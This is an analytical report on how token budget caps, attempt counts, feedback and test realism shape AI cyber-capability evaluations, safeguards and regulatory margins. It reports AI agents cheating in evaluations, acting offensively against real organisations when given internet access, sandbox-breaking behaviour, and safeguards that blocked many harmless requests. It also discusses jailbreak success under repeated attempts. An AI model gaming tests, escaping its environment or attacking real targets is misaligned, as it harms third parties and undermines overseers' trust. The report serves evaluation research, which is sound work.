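Falling prices make a fixed token cap more misleading over time. If the price per token halves, an attacker with the same money can use twice as many tokens. Where success rises with each doubling of tokens, as on AISI's tasks, a model tested under a fixed cap would get the same score every year, while an attacker using that model would become more likely to succeed each time prices fell. Lower prices help evaluators too, but only if they use the savings to raise their caps.

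An attacker can also wait instead of spending more. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. By July 2026 the gap on AISI's tasks had narrowed to about four months, and the open-weight models cost a fraction of what the earlier frontier models had, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, nevertheless expects them to reach the level shown on Zero Energy during 2027, according to Diario TI. If he is right, an attacker with little money will soon be able to do what only the users of a restricted model can do now.

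### What an attacker's money may not buy

AISI calculated its Zero Energy costs at public prices but used models without their safeguards, so an outsider who pays those prices may not get the same service. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. A determined attacker may find tricks that those tests don't include.

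Repeated attempts can weaken this protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of producing an answer, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one. But an attack would require the model to keep complying with requests over hundreds of turns, and OpenAI has extended its safeguards to take account of earlier conversations. It also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of the context.

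Spending heavily on a provider's model increases the risk of detection. Each of the thousands of runs against a target gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, and a blocked account may end it halfway through. A criminal group could have enough money for 100,000 runs and still be unable to complete one without interference. An evaluator who estimates the number of attempts only from the attacker's budget and token prices will therefore overestimate how many are possible on a well-monitored service.

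Open-weight models avoid most of these obstacles, since monitoring and account limits work only when the provider controls access. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks in AISI's tests, but it complied when the testers tried again. However, an attacker who uses an open-weight model has to accept a weaker one. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 both fell behind on The Last Ones, so open-weight models currently plateau on attacks of that length, and more inference may not help.

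AISI points out that even with a willing model, an attacker needs a way into the network and has to avoid or outpace anyone watching it. Newer models don't improve equally at every part of an attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. Haigh thinks the newest models could probably breach some British organisations on their own, and that defenders could detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time.

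## How else does a test differ from a real attack?

A model that solves a challenge with 50M tokens sets a lower bound on its abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats such a bound as firm, but warns that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. Raising the cap can lift the bound for similar challenges. How much it reveals about attacks on real companies depends on the test's other conditions, some of which make the agent's job easier than an attacker's and others harder.

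### The flaw is there to find

The designer of a CTF challenge plants a flaw, so the agent can assume that a solution exists, whereas a real target may have no flaw that the model could find. Suppose only one real target in five has one. A model whose success rate on challenges rises from 5% at 2M tokens to 30% at 50M would succeed against 1% of real targets with the smaller budget and 6% with the larger one. The test would overstate the attacker's success rate fivefold at both budgets, but the attacker would still succeed six times as often with the larger one. Planted flaws can therefore make a score too high without changing the proportion of successes that a cap hides.

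Capture-the-flag tests also make persistence look more useful than it is in a real attack, because every challenge is known to have a solution. A test agent that has made no progress after 40M tokens therefore has good reason to continue, while a real attacker at the same point may be searching for a flaw that doesn't exist.

### Nobody is defending the network

AISI said the ranges it used in April 2026 were easier targets than many real networks. They had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and an agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already had access, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The later Zero Energy range had no human defenders either.

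Defenders would not reduce all successes equally, because a longer attack gives them more time to notice it. If they have a chance d of stopping the attack during each million tokens of activity, then the share of attacks that survive for t million tokens is

share surviving = (1 − d)^t

If d is 2%, a value invented for illustration, 96% of attacks survive for 2M tokens, 82% for 10M and 36% for 50M. In AISI's example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% to 30%, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points when nobody is defending. With these defenders, doubling the budget from 2M to 4M would still add about 5.1 points, but doubling it from 50M to 100M would add only about 1.3. Defenders are therefore most likely to prevent the successes that appear only under a high cap.

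This calculation assumes that defenders could see all of the agent's work, but an attacker could rehearse each step privately on an imitation network. Rehearsing would take more tokens per step, so good defences may increase the budget an attack needs as well as reduce its chance of success.

### Does the agent know when it has succeeded?

Agents in AISI's cyber tests always learned whether they had completed the task, so McFadyen and colleagues could measure the effect of this feedback only on their five other benchmarks. In the runs without feedback, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved each answer. Agents could submit up to 999 answers with or without feedback.

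The table shows the percentage-point gain from allowing more answers after the first, and the gain from raising the token budget above its typical published level.

| Benchmark | More answers, with feedback | More answers, without | Larger budget, with feedback | Larger budget, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
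| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 11.4 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback nearly tripled the gain from further answers and nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget. The agents had no tools for checking their answers to its academic questions, so they could learn that an answer was wrong only from feedback. On TerminalBench, where they could run commands and see the results, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Feedback did seem to shorten the search, since agents made 90% of their gain from further answers within 5 submissions with it and 14 without.

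CTFs are probably closer to TerminalBench and FrontierMath, because the agent can run its exploit and see what happens. An agent that has broken into a database and found a string labelled as the flag hardly needs confirmation. AISI's agents also received no signal about partial progress, so they had to judge whether each intermediate step had worked. Agents would therefore probably keep most of the late gain on CTFs without feedback, though this is an inference from other fields.

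In the runs without feedback, an agent also received credit if any of its answers was right, even if it couldn't tell which one. A real attacker may be able to act on only one of several candidate answers. When McFadyen and colleagues imposed a similar limit by counting only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where something outside the model can already check the work, such as running code. Many attacks have such a check:

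- An attacker who tries to take over a server can see whether it obeys a command.
- Someone who recovers a password can try to log in with it.
- A code-breaker can see whether the decrypted text is readable.

In other attacks, the attacker gets no confirmation of success. A spy who copies a company's files may not know whether they are the important ones or decoys the defenders planted. A saboteur who sends a false command to a power station may not be able to see its physical effect. An intruder who wants to stay hidden for a year can't confirm today that nobody has noticed. A test that ends when the agent submits the right flag leaves out the difficult task of judging whether the attack has worked, and extra tokens may not help with that task.

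### What the agent has to do without

Attackers can use the internet to read the manual for an unfamiliar device, download a tool or look up a newly published flaw. AISI used to allow test agents the same access for this reason. In August 2026, AISI reported that it had tested seven models over 122 runs on two ranges, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

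On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of runs and changes to the design of the tests. AISI could then resume most of its evaluations. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from AISI's partner Irregular, describes a similar problem in which test environments had internet access on by mistake and some models took offensive action in the real world.

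Developers have also restricted access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted its frontier training on the same day without live access, which it considers unnecessary for "most evaluation" as well. Its agents use a stored collection of web pages instead. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has disabled live web access in its internal evaluations.

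These restrictions are sensible, but they can make a capped score understate an attacker even more. An agent that can't read a manual has to rely on memory or work out how the device behaves by experimenting. If reading the relevant page would have taken 20,000 tokens and the experiments take 1M, the agent has much less of its budget left for the attack. It then needs more tokens to reach the same success rate, so a fixed cap cuts off more runs before they succeed.

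Stored pages can supply most manuals and general guides, but not anything published after the evaluator collected the pages. This matters because defenders have had the least time to fix the newest flaws. Evaluators who compare models also need to know what web access each one had, because a newer model tested with less access could appear to have improved less than it did.

Most tests also use a general scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple design for every task. They did not try methods that shift the budget towards promising lines of attack or use a separate checker to guide the search. An attacker could tailor the scaffold to the target and have an expert redirect the agent when it stalls. But better scaffolds don't always help, as METR's comparison on software tasks found no clear advantage for model developers'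 own scaffolds.

### Successes that should not count

An agent can also get a flag without using the skill the challenge is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive. Success through cheating makes the model look more capable than it is.

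A larger budget gives the agent more opportunities for such invalid successes. If an agent can't solve a challenge properly but has a 1% chance per million tokens of reaching the flag by a forbidden route, its chance of an invalid success is about 2.5% under a 2.5M-token cap and about 40% under a 50M-token cap. On a capability curve, this increase looks the same as the benefit of a longer search, so an evaluator who doesn't check how the agent got each flag could wrongly conclude that the smaller cap had hidden real ability.

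Published solutions can distort how much a larger budget appears to help. A model that saw a solution in training can often solve the challenge quickly, which raises its score at small budgets and leaves less room for improvement, so the budget can seem less important than it is. An agent that finds a solution online during the run may do so only after its own ideas have failed, which raises its score at large budgets and can make the budget seem more important than it is.

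In AISI's cyber evaluations, models tried to break the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An attempt inflates a score only if it succeeds and the evaluator misses it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected them. Cheating is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the rising curves in AISI's work. But longer runs take more time to review, and AISI expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

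Some successes that break a test's rules would still be useful to an attacker. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, gives the agent a particular flaw to exploit. A second AI agent judges whether the exploit used that flaw or an easier one in the same program. Excluding the easier route is right if the aim is to measure skill with the given flaw, but an attacker would take it. A route through the evaluator's own test software, however, would not exist on a real target. An evaluator concerned with danger rather than skill should therefore ask whether an attacker could use an unintended route, as well as whether the rules allowed it.

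### Real software with no planted flaw

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark removes some of the advantages an agent has in a CTF. The agent receives a security goal for a current piece of software or hardware, such as a database or a phone. Irregular does not plant a vulnerability or set a route to the goal. The agent may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

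Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both had scored far higher on Irregular's narrower challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, where Astra averaged 100%. The two sets differ in difficulty and subject as well as realism, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of planted flaws alone. But a model can score nearly perfectly on well-defined challenges and still often fail on real systems.

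| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predicted difficulty levels did not match these models' results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A CTF's designer knows the solution and can time a person who follows it. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that challenges without a set route need a different method, so Irregular estimates their difficulty beforehand and adjusts it later using verified solutions, partial progress and the routes that models took. An attacker faces the same uncertainty about which targets will be easy.

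The failure of both models on Elite challenges is less informative than it sounds, because there may be few of them. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes mean that the three lower tiers contain at least about 195 of the 226 challenges, which leaves at most about 30 in Elite.

Irregular gives no token budget for these results, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have led to more solves. The 140 challenges that Astra failed may include some that needed more tokens, some that were beyond its skill and some with no flaw that anyone could find. Irregular reports that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same price per token. An attacker would also pay for the failed runs, which could make the saving per success larger or smaller.

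The new flaws that Astra found are stronger evidence of danger than captured flags because they exist in products that people use. One, in a widely deployed database system, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several versions, including the latest. The flaw wasn't planted for a test, and an attacker would only still need to reach a vulnerable server.

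Two other discoveries were made in real software, but the test conditions left out part of what a real attack would need. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. A real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. The third discovery let a phone app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, so an attacker would first need to get an app with that permission onto the phone.

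### Which kinds of attack does a capped score understate?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as direct predictions of harm, but it is weak evidence about budget caps. Safeguards, defenders or delayed adoption by criminals could each have limited the harm, even if the model could do more with a larger budget than its scores suggested.

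A capped score is most likely to understate an attacker who searches for flaws in software that they can copy. They can work in private, where defenders can't interrupt them, and test an exploit by running it. They can also use the internet, consult experts and make repeated attempts. The score could instead overstate their chances, mainly because many real programs contain no flaw that the model can find. This matters less to an attacker who would accept a flaw in any of a hundred programs than to one who needs to break a particular program. Astra's discoveries on FrontierCyber show that this kind of search can succeed without a planted flaw, but they don't show how the success rate changes with the budget.

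Attacks on weakly defended networks are also fairly close to the test conditions. If nobody monitors the network, a cyber range's lack of defenders is realistic, and an attacker can let the model run for a long time. Tests with low budget caps probably understate what a model can do once it is inside such a network. But they leave out the work of getting in, so they may still overstate the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

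A capped test could either understate or overstate how well an attacker would do against a closely monitored network. A small cap hides successes that take a long time, but defenders would stop some of those attacks and some of the quicker ones. Expert help and careful preparation could help the attacker make up for part of that loss. Without tests in which people actively defend the network, we have no good basis for raising a capped score to allow for a richer attacker. Even an uncapped score may already be too high if it comes from an undefended range.

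The evidence is thinnest for attacks that give the attacker no confirmation of success, such as sabotage with effects the attacker can't observe. CTF scores probably overstate a model's ability to complete these attacks, because capturing a flag tests whether the model can break in but not whether it can judge if the attack achieved its purpose. A larger budget might give the model more ways to check, such as a more accurate replica of the target, but the feedback results from Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the gains from spending more can shrink considerably when an agent can't tell whether it is right.

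## How do developers, institutes and regulators allow for larger budgets?

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retires its internal CTF suite because recent models had saturated it, meaning that they all scored too high to be told apart. OpenAI now relies on six other benchmarks, on long tests that its own experts supervise, and on outside tests by Irregular.

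The new tests also need budgets, which the card reports unevenly. It comes closest to a capability curve for ExploitGym, where the agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI plots the success rate on 869 challenges against output tokens. It set no time limit but capped the tokens at a level the text doesn't give. Output tokens also exclude everything the agent rereads at each turn, so readers can't compare this curve directly with AISI's curves, which count total tokens.

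In SRE-Bench, agents must work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for four, counting the tokens from all four. This is a fair way to show what retrying achieves, because an attacker would pay for every attempt. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, although Sol used about four times as many output tokens.

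ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It awards credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code. OpenAI pools the results of five attempts, so if one attempt achieves six steps and another achieves four of those plus two new ones, the model gets credit for eight. Any attempt that runs the attacker's code earns full credit.

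Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so a larger budget couldn't have raised its score. Recall of published flaws may have helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

Irregular's results in the card depend heavily on how attempts are counted. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attacks, Astra solved nine at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. Sol solved six at least once and averaged 27%. Taken alone, the number of attacks solved at least once would make Sol look far more reliable than it is, while the average success rate would understate an attacker who can keep trying.

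### Long runs with no human help

OpenAI set its largest budgets for the expert-led tests. It gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra had web access, ran at the highest reasoning setting and could direct up to 64 subagents, which are copies of an agent that work on parts of a task. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the official release's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The operating-system attack took less than 12 hours.

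If all 64 subagents had worked throughout the first 29 hours, they would have put in 1,856 agent-hours. The card doesn't give the token count or the cost, so it is unclear which attackers could afford the same search. It also doesn't give the number of such searches that failed.

The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but OpenAI did not allow them to suggest ideas or steer the research. According to the card, in most such work a human researcher points the agent to promising code and keeps it from following dead ends. The test therefore represents an attacker with plenty of computing power but no expertise to add.

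OpenAI has sometimes described its testing more strongly than the method supports. In its August updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Reasoning effort affects how much reasoning a model does before it answers or acts. It doesn't determine how many attempts an attacker makes, how good their scaffold is or whether they train the model further, so the highest setting cannot give an upper bound on what attackers could achieve.

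In November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI found that the new model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra had attempted without refusing. Astra's own scores were therefore well below what someone able to retrain it could get.

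The Astra card does account for an attacker's budget in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it withholds harmful help in all n, and OpenAI plots the result against n. An evaluator could plot hacking results the same way, against the number of runs or the total tokens.

### Anthropic's negative finding

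Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The strength of that finding depends on how hard the testers searched, because a model that needs 100M tokens to invent a new attack would not produce one in runs that end at 10M.

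Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic tested it on a benchmark of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article gives no budget for either model. Opus 5.5 may have missed some flaws because it couldn't recognise them, and others because its search ended too soon. An attacker could fix only the second problem by spending more on the same model.

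Outside testing can reduce a developer's influence over such choices. AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. But an outside evaluator that uses the same low cap as the developer will miss the same late successes.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned deadline for releasing its weights. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

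The institutes ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100M tokens per run. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. One run completed the whole attack, which is the result that matters most to an attacker who can retry, but it isn't visible in the average. If that run counts as 32 steps, the other nine averaged about 15.

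On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never used any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the strongest models did so with 20 of them on average. A model with a true success rate of 7% on similar tasks would still fail all 41 about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence that Kimi K3 rarely succeeds under those conditions, but weaker evidence about what it could do with longer or repeated runs.

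Astra's 100% and Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench are hard to compare because OpenAI pooled five attempts per flaw, while the joint assessment gives neither the number of attempts nor the token limit. If the institutes used only one attempt per flaw, OpenAI's method would have given Kimi K3 an equal or higher score.

The assessment calls its results preliminary and warns that Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed only selective testing. It also notes that The Last Ones gives an agent advantages, such as the lack of defenders. These mainly suggest that the score could overstate the danger in a real attack. The assessment doesn't discuss what might happen above 100M tokens, where AISI had expected further gains.

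The table compiles the details disclosed in the written accounts of these tests. It includes AISI's July tests of isolated challenges, which had an additional check at a higher cap.

| Test | What the agent gets | Cap | Attempts | Results at several budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, ExploitBench | A known flaw and its fix | Not stated | 5, pooled | By reasoning effort |
| Astra, ExploitGym | A known flaw and a way to trigger it | Tokens, amount not stated | Not stated | Yes, by output tokens |
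| Astra, SRE-Bench | A program without source code | Not stated | 1 and 4 | By number of attempts |
| Astra, expert-led tests | Source code, web access, up to 64 subagents | Not stated | Not stated | No, only time to success |
| Kimi K3, ExploitBench | A known flaw | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | Access to an undefended network | 100M tokens | 10 | No |
| GLM-5.2, isolated challenges | A separate puzzle for each skill | 2.5M tokens | 5 | Comparison repeated at 50M |

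AISI is the most open about underestimation, acknowledging that both its 2.5M cap and its setup can make scores too low. OpenAI gives more detail on some individual tests, but the Astra card has no similar warning about its cyber scores.

### Is the margin a number, an alert level or a judgement?

A developer can allow for what its tests missed by adding an elicitation margin, but developers use the word "margin" for several different things.

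Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a numerical buffer, which the first version, in 2023, set at a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods). Anthropic wanted to catch a dangerous capability before further training carried a model past the threshold. An attacker who buys more inference doesn't need further training, so even a generous buffer of this kind might not cover them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

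Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and the company sets alert thresholds on its tests so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches one. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for a level of cyber capability, though Google judged that it had not reached the level itself. An alert gives the company a reason to investigate further, including with larger budgets, but this works only if the first test's budget cap is high enough for the model to trigger the alert.

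OpenAI has relied on judgement. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility". This caution could cover a poor scaffold or missing tests as well as a low token cap. However, outsiders can't tell how much doubt OpenAI requires before it acts.

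The Critical threshold leaves similar room for judgement. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit flaws in many hardened systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Neither route includes a success rate or a budget. In biology, by contrast, the Astra card gives indicative thresholds for some tests. On one that involves predicting how viruses evolve, where lower scores mean greater ability, Astra scored 13.13, short of the 9.40 threshold.

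Anthropic's current "safety margin" applies to safeguards rather than test scores. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable's classifiers, the programs that detect and block risky requests, because the model's cyber capabilities had increased. These classifiers would block some harmless requests to let fewer dangerous ones through. The Opus 5.5 card describes a similar margin against jailbreaks as temporary. Such margins may reduce the harm from a capability that the tests missed, but they don't correct the measurement. They also don't protect against someone who has stolen the weights and runs the model without the classifiers.

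Critics have complained about the lack of clear numbers. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, wrote that Anthropic's decisions about its risk thresholds are "ultimately a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. On biological risk, he agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher score would have changed it. The same question matters for cyber tests, because without an answer nobody outside the company can work out whether a larger budget might have changed the decision.

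But a capability threshold needs a rule for handling uncertainty as well as a number. The Opus 5.5 card reports that Anthropic's measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. According to thezvi, METR later estimated that AI had made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to three times. A company that acts on the central estimate, which is just short of a doubling, could reach the opposite decision from one that acts on the upper end, which is well past it.

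### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. The Act doesn't set a number of tokens or attempts.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes into more detail. It is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show that it does in another way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

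The Code's safety and security chapter covers offensive hacking and addresses budgets in three places:

- On elicitation, signatories should minimise the risk of underestimating a model, for example by adjusting the compute it uses at inference, its scaffold and its tools. They should at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse it.
- On resources, evaluation teams should have enough compute for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
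- On risk decisions, signatories should include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their assessments, including tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability.

The duty to match likely misusers is the most demanding of these for hacking tests. If the threat is a criminal group that will spend $10,000 on a target, a single $10 run doesn't match it. The evaluator would need many more runs, a longer run, or a defensible way to estimate what the extra spending would achieve. If the threat includes a state, no ordinary testing budget will match the attacker's, so the evaluator has to rely more on the safety margin.

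The Code lets signatories decide which misusers are relevant and how large the margin should be. That flexibility is reasonable, because a fixed token limit would soon become outdated as prices fell and models changed. But a developer could weaken the requirement by assuming an attacker with little money. Regulators can check this only if the developer reports the assumed budget along with the score.

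In the United States, NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations is voluntary. The Kimi K3 assessment was not a licensing decision either. Neither CAISI nor AISI is a regulator, and the assessment sets no conditions for releasing the model's weights.

### When could a higher cap change the decision?

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model's success rate reaches a threshold h. The model scores s under the test's cap, and a larger budget would add g points. The cap can change the decision only when

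s < h ≤ s + g

In AISI's example, a model's score rises from 5% to 30% with a larger budget. A developer with a threshold of 25% would add safeguards after testing with the larger budget but not after testing with the smaller one. If the model had already scored 40% under the smaller cap, raising the cap would not change the decision.

OpenAI's classification of Astra in September 2026 resembles the second case. The model had already found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks. More tokens might have produced further attacks, but they couldn't have raised the classification, because Critical is OpenAI's highest category. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber features. The Zero Energy results in December showed that tests under AISI's common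 caps would have missed much of what Astra could do, but by then OpenAI had long been treating the model as Critical.

Precaution can have the same effect for a model below the threshold. Once OpenAI had decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, a better score would only have confirmed the decision. But stronger safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Anthropic cut cybersecurity blocks by about 60% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 and said the safeguards were equally robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. So a developer can't simply treat every model as dangerous and ignore the test results.

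Caps matter most when a developer uses a low score to rule out a danger. Astra's failure on FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, for example, is based on only seven challenges. A model able to solve 35% of such challenges would fail all seven about 5% of the time, even before allowing for a larger budget. That result would be a weak basis for relaxing safeguards, but the decision did not depend on it because OpenAI had other evidence of danger.

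A mistaken low score can also do harm before release. OpenAI's requirements for a Critical model cover development as well as deployment, because the model could take unauthorised actions without any malicious user. In that case, the relevant budget is whatever the developer's own training and testing systems allow. A company that limits a capability test to 2.5M tokens but lets agents work for days in its internal systems may use weaker protections than it needs. The developer should compare the test cap with its own longest runs, which it can measure exactly, and with an estimate of what criminals could pay.

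The developer of a closed model can correct some mistakes after release. It can retest the model with more tokens, tighten safeguards, block suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. Harm may occur in the meantime, but the developer doesn't have to keep basing access on the original score.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, AISI points out, people can remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it on private systems where no one can monitor them. The developer can't limit how much they later spend on inference, or stop them from improving the scaffold or training the model on hacking tasks. When developers test a model before releasing its weights, they therefore need to consider what attackers could do with it over the years it remains useful, as inference gets cheaper.

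Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made 29 runs would have a 95% chance of completing the attack at least once. AISI estimated that a 100M-token run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, and at that price 29 runs would cost about $1,300. Kimi K3's price may differ, and with so few runs its true success rate could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 45%. Even so, an evaluator could not use the low completion rate to rule out a successful attack on a network like this one.

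Cheap models also weaken the financial argument for a low cap. AISI put the cost of a 100M-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, based on the developer's advertised prices. At that rate, ten billion-token runs would cost $119. The runs might take a long time, and the model might stall, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did on The Last Ones. But when a release can't be reversed, finding out whether the model stalls is worth far more than $119.

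A budget cap distorts comparisons between open and closed models less than it distorts decisions about release. AISI used the same limits for both when it estimated how far open-weight models trail the frontier, and the closest matches on isolated challenges stayed the same at the higher cap. That estimate helps defenders judge how long they have to prepare. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how capable it is in absolute terms, and a low cap can make two equally dangerous models both look safe.

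## Should a test report a curve, a margin or an upper bound?

An evaluator who can't match an attacker's spending can allow for it by publishing a curve of success rate against budget, adding a margin to the score at one budget, or estimating an upper bound that a given attacker's success rate is unlikely to exceed. A curve needs the fewest assumptions, but it stops at the largest budget the evaluator paid for. Margins and upper bounds extend beyond that budget, so they depend on guesses about how the model would perform there.

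### What to report with a curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over a wide range of budgets. The high end of the curve indicates what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the low end indicates how many other people could afford to misuse the model. They also want evaluators to state their protocol and explain why it fits the attacker they have in mind. The protocol includes how many answers an agent may submit, what feedback it gets, and whether the budget pays for one long run or several shorter ones. Anyone comparing generations of models should use the same protocol and budgets for all of them.

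By July 2026, AISI was testing frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reporting how reach and reliability changed with budget. If a curve is still rising when the test ends, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also favours plotting scores against compute or time. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes updating developers' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

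A curve of average success can hide large differences between tasks. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs because it always solves the same 30% of tasks, two runs will both succeed on 30% of tasks. If every task instead has the same 30% chance in each run, both will succeed on only 9%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains that repeated runs can therefore reveal differences that the average cannot. It cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each task along with the average.

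Test reports should also separate runs that hit the cap from runs that ended for other reasons. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) does this for language models answering questions, and the same distinction would help with hacking tests. Suppose 20 of 100 runs find the flag, 30 end because the agent gives up or uses its last submission, and 50 hit the cap. More tokens could have helped only those 50, so if they had continued with the same scaffold, the final success rate would have been between 20% and 70%.

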